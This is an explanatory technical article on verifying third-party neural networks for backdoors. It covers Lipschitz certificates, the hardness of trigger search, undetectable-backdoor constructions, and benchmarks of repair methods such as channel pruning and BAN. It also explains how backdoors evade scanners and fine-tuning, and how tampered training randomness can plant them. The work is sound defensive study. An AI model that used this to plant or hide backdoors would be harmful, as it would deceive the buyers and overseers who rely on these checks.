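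The hardest part for a defender is getting labelled examples. In another experiment, the backdoor fired only if the input contained all of k secret strings. The defender used a search program to propose likely triggers and labelled them by whether the model produced the attacker's phrase. With up to 2 strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With 3 to 8 strings, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and with 10, most runs failed to recover the rule from 10,000 examples. The search used the attacker's phrase as its target, so a defender who doesn't know what the hidden behaviour looks like would find this harder.

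## Checking a model that someone else has trained

A bank that receives a finished model needs to check whether a promised limit holds. If the model's design enforces the limit, the bank can confirm this from the weights without trusting the trainer. No known method can always determine in a reasonable time whether an arbitrary network satisfies the limit.

### When the design carries the limit

For a Lipschitz network, the bank recomputes the layer norms and uses them to certify the answers to its own test inputs. A monotone network with non-negative weights is easier to check, because the bank only has to look at the signs of the weights and the activation functions.

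The bank should rebuild the network in its own code, since a program from the seller could contain steps that are not in the layers the bank checked. As Chiron and colleagues point out, the product of Lipschitz constants must cover activation functions, pooling and normalization as well as the weight matrices. Batch normalization, for example, divides values by a stored standard deviation and multiplies them by a trained factor. If the standard deviation is 0.01 and the factor is 1, this step alone can multiply the difference between two inputs by 100, and leaving it out would make every certified radius 100 times too large.

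A similar mistake is common with convolutions, where people arrange a filter's weights as a small matrix and take the norm of that matrix. For a 3 by 3 filter in which every weight is 1/3, this gives 1. But the filter makes an evenly grey image three times as bright, except at the edges, so its true norm is close to 3. Over ten such layers, the shortcut would understate the bound by a factor of about 59,000.

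The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Suppose one layer adds 16,777,216 to a value and the next subtracts it. Added constants don't affect any norm, so the bank computes a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the pair. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart, so a value of 0.99 comes out as 0 and a value of 1.01 comes out as 2.

To rule out such jumps, the bank needs an upper bound e on the rounding error in any score. It can work one out from the sizes of the inputs, the weights and the added constants. The certified radius then shrinks to

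(m − 4e) / (√2 · L),

because rounding can affect both of the leading scores, at both the original and the changed input. With a margin of 0.2, L = 1 and e = 0.01, the radius falls from 0.141 to 0.113.

If the bank later compresses the model by storing its weights less precisely, it has to recompute the bound. This is easy, since a layer's norm can grow by at most the norm of the change to its weights.

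### When the network is arbitrary

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it for every network unless P = NP. Wurm shows that checking an arbitrary ReLU network for monotonicity is as hard as certifying its robustness. A counterexample is quick to confirm, but no known efficient algorithm can always prove that none exists.

The proof turns a logic formula into a network g(z). The output of g is zero everywhere if the formula has no solution, and it reaches 1 at any solution. Wurm then adds an input t between 0 and 1 and defines the output as

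ReLU(g(z) − t).

If the formula has no solution, the output is always zero and so never falls. At a solution, raising t from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0. An efficient program for checking monotonicity could therefore also efficiently determine whether any such formula has a solution. The network in the proof resembles a model with a backdoor because it does nothing unusual until an input solves the formula.

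Searching for a trigger is harder than certifying robustness, because a scanner looking for a patch that forces a certain answer has to search over all patches and, for each one, over all the images that might carry it. Wurm proves that this problem is one level above robustness certification in the polynomial hierarchy, a standard ranking of problems by difficulty. Unless the hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely, no scanner can find every such patch using a number of robustness checks that grows only polynomially with the network's size.

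Practical scanners therefore guess promising patches. Many let the patch take any real value so that they can follow the slope of the output, although pixels can only take discrete values. Wurm gives an example of a clean network in which this relaxed search finds a "trigger" that no allowed patch could produce, and suggests that this may explain some of these scanners' false alarms.

These results concern the networks that are hardest to check, and many real ones are easier. That is less reassuring than usual, because a dishonest trainer can choose a hard one. The bank can protect itself by refusing any model that doesn't come in a form it can check.

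### Certificates and undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues argue that a planter could make a classifier with an adversarial example for every input look exactly like a robust one. This can't happen if honest training produces certificates that the bank can efficiently check. Under their definition, a backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A, the difference

|Pr[A accepts an honest model] − Pr[A accepts a backdoored model]|

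is negligible. Let A compute a Lipschitz bound from the weights, try 20 random inputs, and accept if at least one of them has a certified radius of r or more. Suppose honest training produces models that certify 40% of inputs at this radius. A then accepts an honest model with a probability of 1 − 0.6²⁰, or more than 99.99%. If a backdoor can switch the answer to every input with a change smaller than r, no input has a valid certificate at radius r, so A never accepts. The difference is almost 1, and the backdoor is detectable.

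A backdoor that works on only some inputs can pass this test, but the certificates still limit how many inputs it can affect. If a model certifies 41.2% of images at a radius of 36/255, as the largest LipNeXt did on ImageNet, triggers smaller than that radius can work on at most 58.8% of the images. The bank can see which inputs lack certificates and send them to a human reviewer.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trigger can be undetectable to someone who can read the weights, but only for two simple designs. One multiplies the input by random weights, takes cosines of the results, and trains only the final layer. Even without a trigger, networks of this kind get only small certificates from their layer norms. With k cosines and final weights of length w, the score cannot exceed w√k, but the product of the layer constants is at least about 2πw√k. The certified radius is therefore at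 most about 1/(2π), or 0.16. The theorem allows triggers of length d^ε, where d is the number of input entries and ε is a small positive number. This length is more than 1, which is outside the certified radius, so the theorem doesn't conflict with these certificates.

Their theorem also applies if the trainer uses a certifiably robust method for the final layer. But the resulting certificate covers changes to the cosines, not to the input. To certify against input changes, the bank would have to include the first layer, which can greatly magnify small changes.

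The bank could instead check the training. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a trainer can prove cryptographically that it ran a prescribed procedure on prescribed data. The bank must also supply the random numbers, or get proof that the trainer drew them honestly, because a trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering with them alone. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. This approach also doesn't help a bank that hired the firm for its expertise and has no procedure to prescribe.

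### Searching a grid

With a Lipschitz bound, a tester can find a trigger without hitting it exactly. Suppose a model decides its answer from a single score with Lipschitz bound L, and an input with the trigger gets the attacker's chosen answer with a margin of m. The model then gives the same answer to every input within a distance of m/L, so any test in that region will expose the backdoor.

Suppose m/L is just over 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm and every input entry lies between 0 and 1. Then the ten values 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 are enough for each entry, because every possible input is within 0.05 of some combination of them.

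| Entries in the input | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ |
| 3,072 (a small colour image) | 10³⁰⁷² |

At a million tests per second, 10¹⁰ tests take just under three hours, but a search over images is infeasible. If the radius of 0.05 is measured in the ℓ2 norm, the grid has to be finer, and searching 10 entries takes about 10¹⁵ tests, or more than 30 years at the same speed.

The tester must be able to recognize a wrong answer. A bank could review 1,000 loan decisions by hand, but to check 10¹⁰ it would need its own rule to compare them with, such as a maximum loan-to-income ratio.

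The grid can miss triggers whose answers have a margin smaller than m. The bank can address this by sending every decision with a margin below m to a human reviewer. Each decision the model then makes alone must match the decision at a nearby grid point, which the bank has already checked.

### Why average sensitivity misleads

Testers sometimes measure how much a model's output changes on average when its input changes. For a model with binary inputs, a standard measure is total influence, which is the sum over all input bits of the probability that flipping the bit changes the output on a random input.

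Suppose a hidden behaviour switches on only if 20 particular bits all have the right values. Flipping one of these bits changes the output only if the other 19 are already right, which has a probability of 1/2¹⁹. The total influence of the switch is

20 / 2¹⁹ ≈ 0.00004.

By comparison, a model that copies one bit of its input has a total influence of 1. But at the few inputs where all 20 bits are right, flipping any one of them changes the switch's output. At nearly all other inputs, flipping a single bit has no effect.

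Longer triggers make the average sensitivity even lower. For a switch on 64 bits, the total influence is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸. Low average sensitivity is therefore no evidence that a model lacks a backdoor, and neither is a low average slope on test data. A Lipschitz constant is useful against triggers because it is a maximum over all pairs of inputs, including those a tester would never try.

### Repairing a suspicious network

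Some repair methods look for unusually sensitive parts of a network and remove or retrain them. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) proposed an early example, channel pruning for image networks. Each layer of such a network has many channels, each with its own filter. The researchers noticed that the channels that reacted most to a trigger also tended to have high Lipschitz bounds. Their method computes a norm for each channel's weights and removes any channel whose norm exceeds its layer's average by more than a set threshold, which was three standard deviations on CIFAR-10 and five on the larger Tiny ImageNet. It needs no data and took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor.

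*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) detects backdoors by changing a network's weights instead of its input. The method searches for small weight changes that cause as many errors as possible on clean images. A network with a backdoor misclassifies many of these images as the attacker's target class. In tests on 360 networks, the method correctly identified whether a network had a backdoor 97.2% of the time, with no false alarms on the 60 clean networks. To repair a network, the researchers trained it further to give correct answers both with and without the harmful weight changes.

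Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) retested channel pruning in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*. The table gives averages over three to seven kinds of attack. Attack success is the share of images with a trigger for which the model gives the answer the attacker chose.

| Method and test | Data | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) |
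|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel pruning, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 2.8 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| Channel pruning, 2022 | Tiny ImageNet | 97.5 | 1.9 | 63.4 | 62.4 |
| Channel pruning, 2025 | CIFAR-10 | 99.7 | 29.3 | 93.7 | 75.7 |
| Channel pruning, 2025 | Traffic signs | 99.0 | 52.0 | 94.2 | 80.8 |
| Channel pruning, 2025 | Tiny ImageNet | 99.8 | 1.8 | 62.2 | 52.6 |
| BAN, 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 99.3 | 2.2 | 93.8 | 92.4 |
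| BAN, 2024 | ImageNet, 200 classes | 99.8 | 1.5 | 77.4 | 71.6 |

Channel pruning did much worse on CIFAR-10 in the 2025 tests than in the 2022 tests, even though both sets of tests used the same type of network and several of the same attacks. The largest difference was for an attack that slightly warps the image. In 2022, pruning reduced this attack's success to 0.6%. In 2025, the pruned network gave the planter's answer to every image with the trigger and was only 10% accurate on clean images, no better than guessing. Without this attack, the 2025 averages on CIFAR-10 after pruning are 15% attack success and 89% clean accuracy.

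*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests channel pruning on models that describe images and answer questions about them. After pruning, the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 ranged from 1% to 94%, depending on the attack and the task. On Qwen3-VL, it stayed above 93% for every attack.

*MARS* (2025) points out that channel pruning relies on an observed correlation, and that removing too many channels lowers accuracy while removing too few leaves the backdoor working. Zheng and colleagues found that a pruning threshold of about nine standard deviations worked best for one type of network but did not work for others.

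Neither method gives a certificate. Channel pruning removes channels that stand out from the rest of their layer, but it sets no limit on the product of the norms that remain. It also computes the norms with the convolution shortcut, which can understate them. BAN depends on a search that may miss the weight changes that would reveal a backdoor. Attackers who know how a defence works can often design a backdoor to get around it, so success against existing attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop future ones. A buyer also can't measure the success rate of an unknown trigger, so they can't confirm that a repair has worked.

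Two newer methods did better in tests reported in the papers that introduced them. For each class, Iwahana and colleagues calculate the smallest shift in the network's last internal layer that would move all the clean examples into that class. An unusually small shift suggests a backdoor, and they train the network to resist that shift. This reduced average attack success to 2.4% on both CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs. But the cut-off for "unusually small" had to differ between datasets. The CIFAR-10 cut-off would have falsely flagged a clean Tiny ImageNet network.

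Yang and colleagues compare the weight changes from the suspect training with those from a few steps of training on clean data, then remove the directions of change that appear only in the suspect model. With 64 clean examples, this reduced attack success to zero in all 24 of their main tests. The method requires the weights from before the suspect training, and the comparison would miss any backdoor already in them.

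Many buyers would train a suspicious model further on their own clean data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that whoever planted the trigger can make this useless. They show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer and about the same size, so that its outputs stay the same but gradient descent, the usual training method, never changes its weights. This works because the rewritten network has enough redundancy that changing any single weight doesn't affect the output. BAN changes many weights at once before it computes the training update, so the proof doesn't rule out that BAN could work on such a network.
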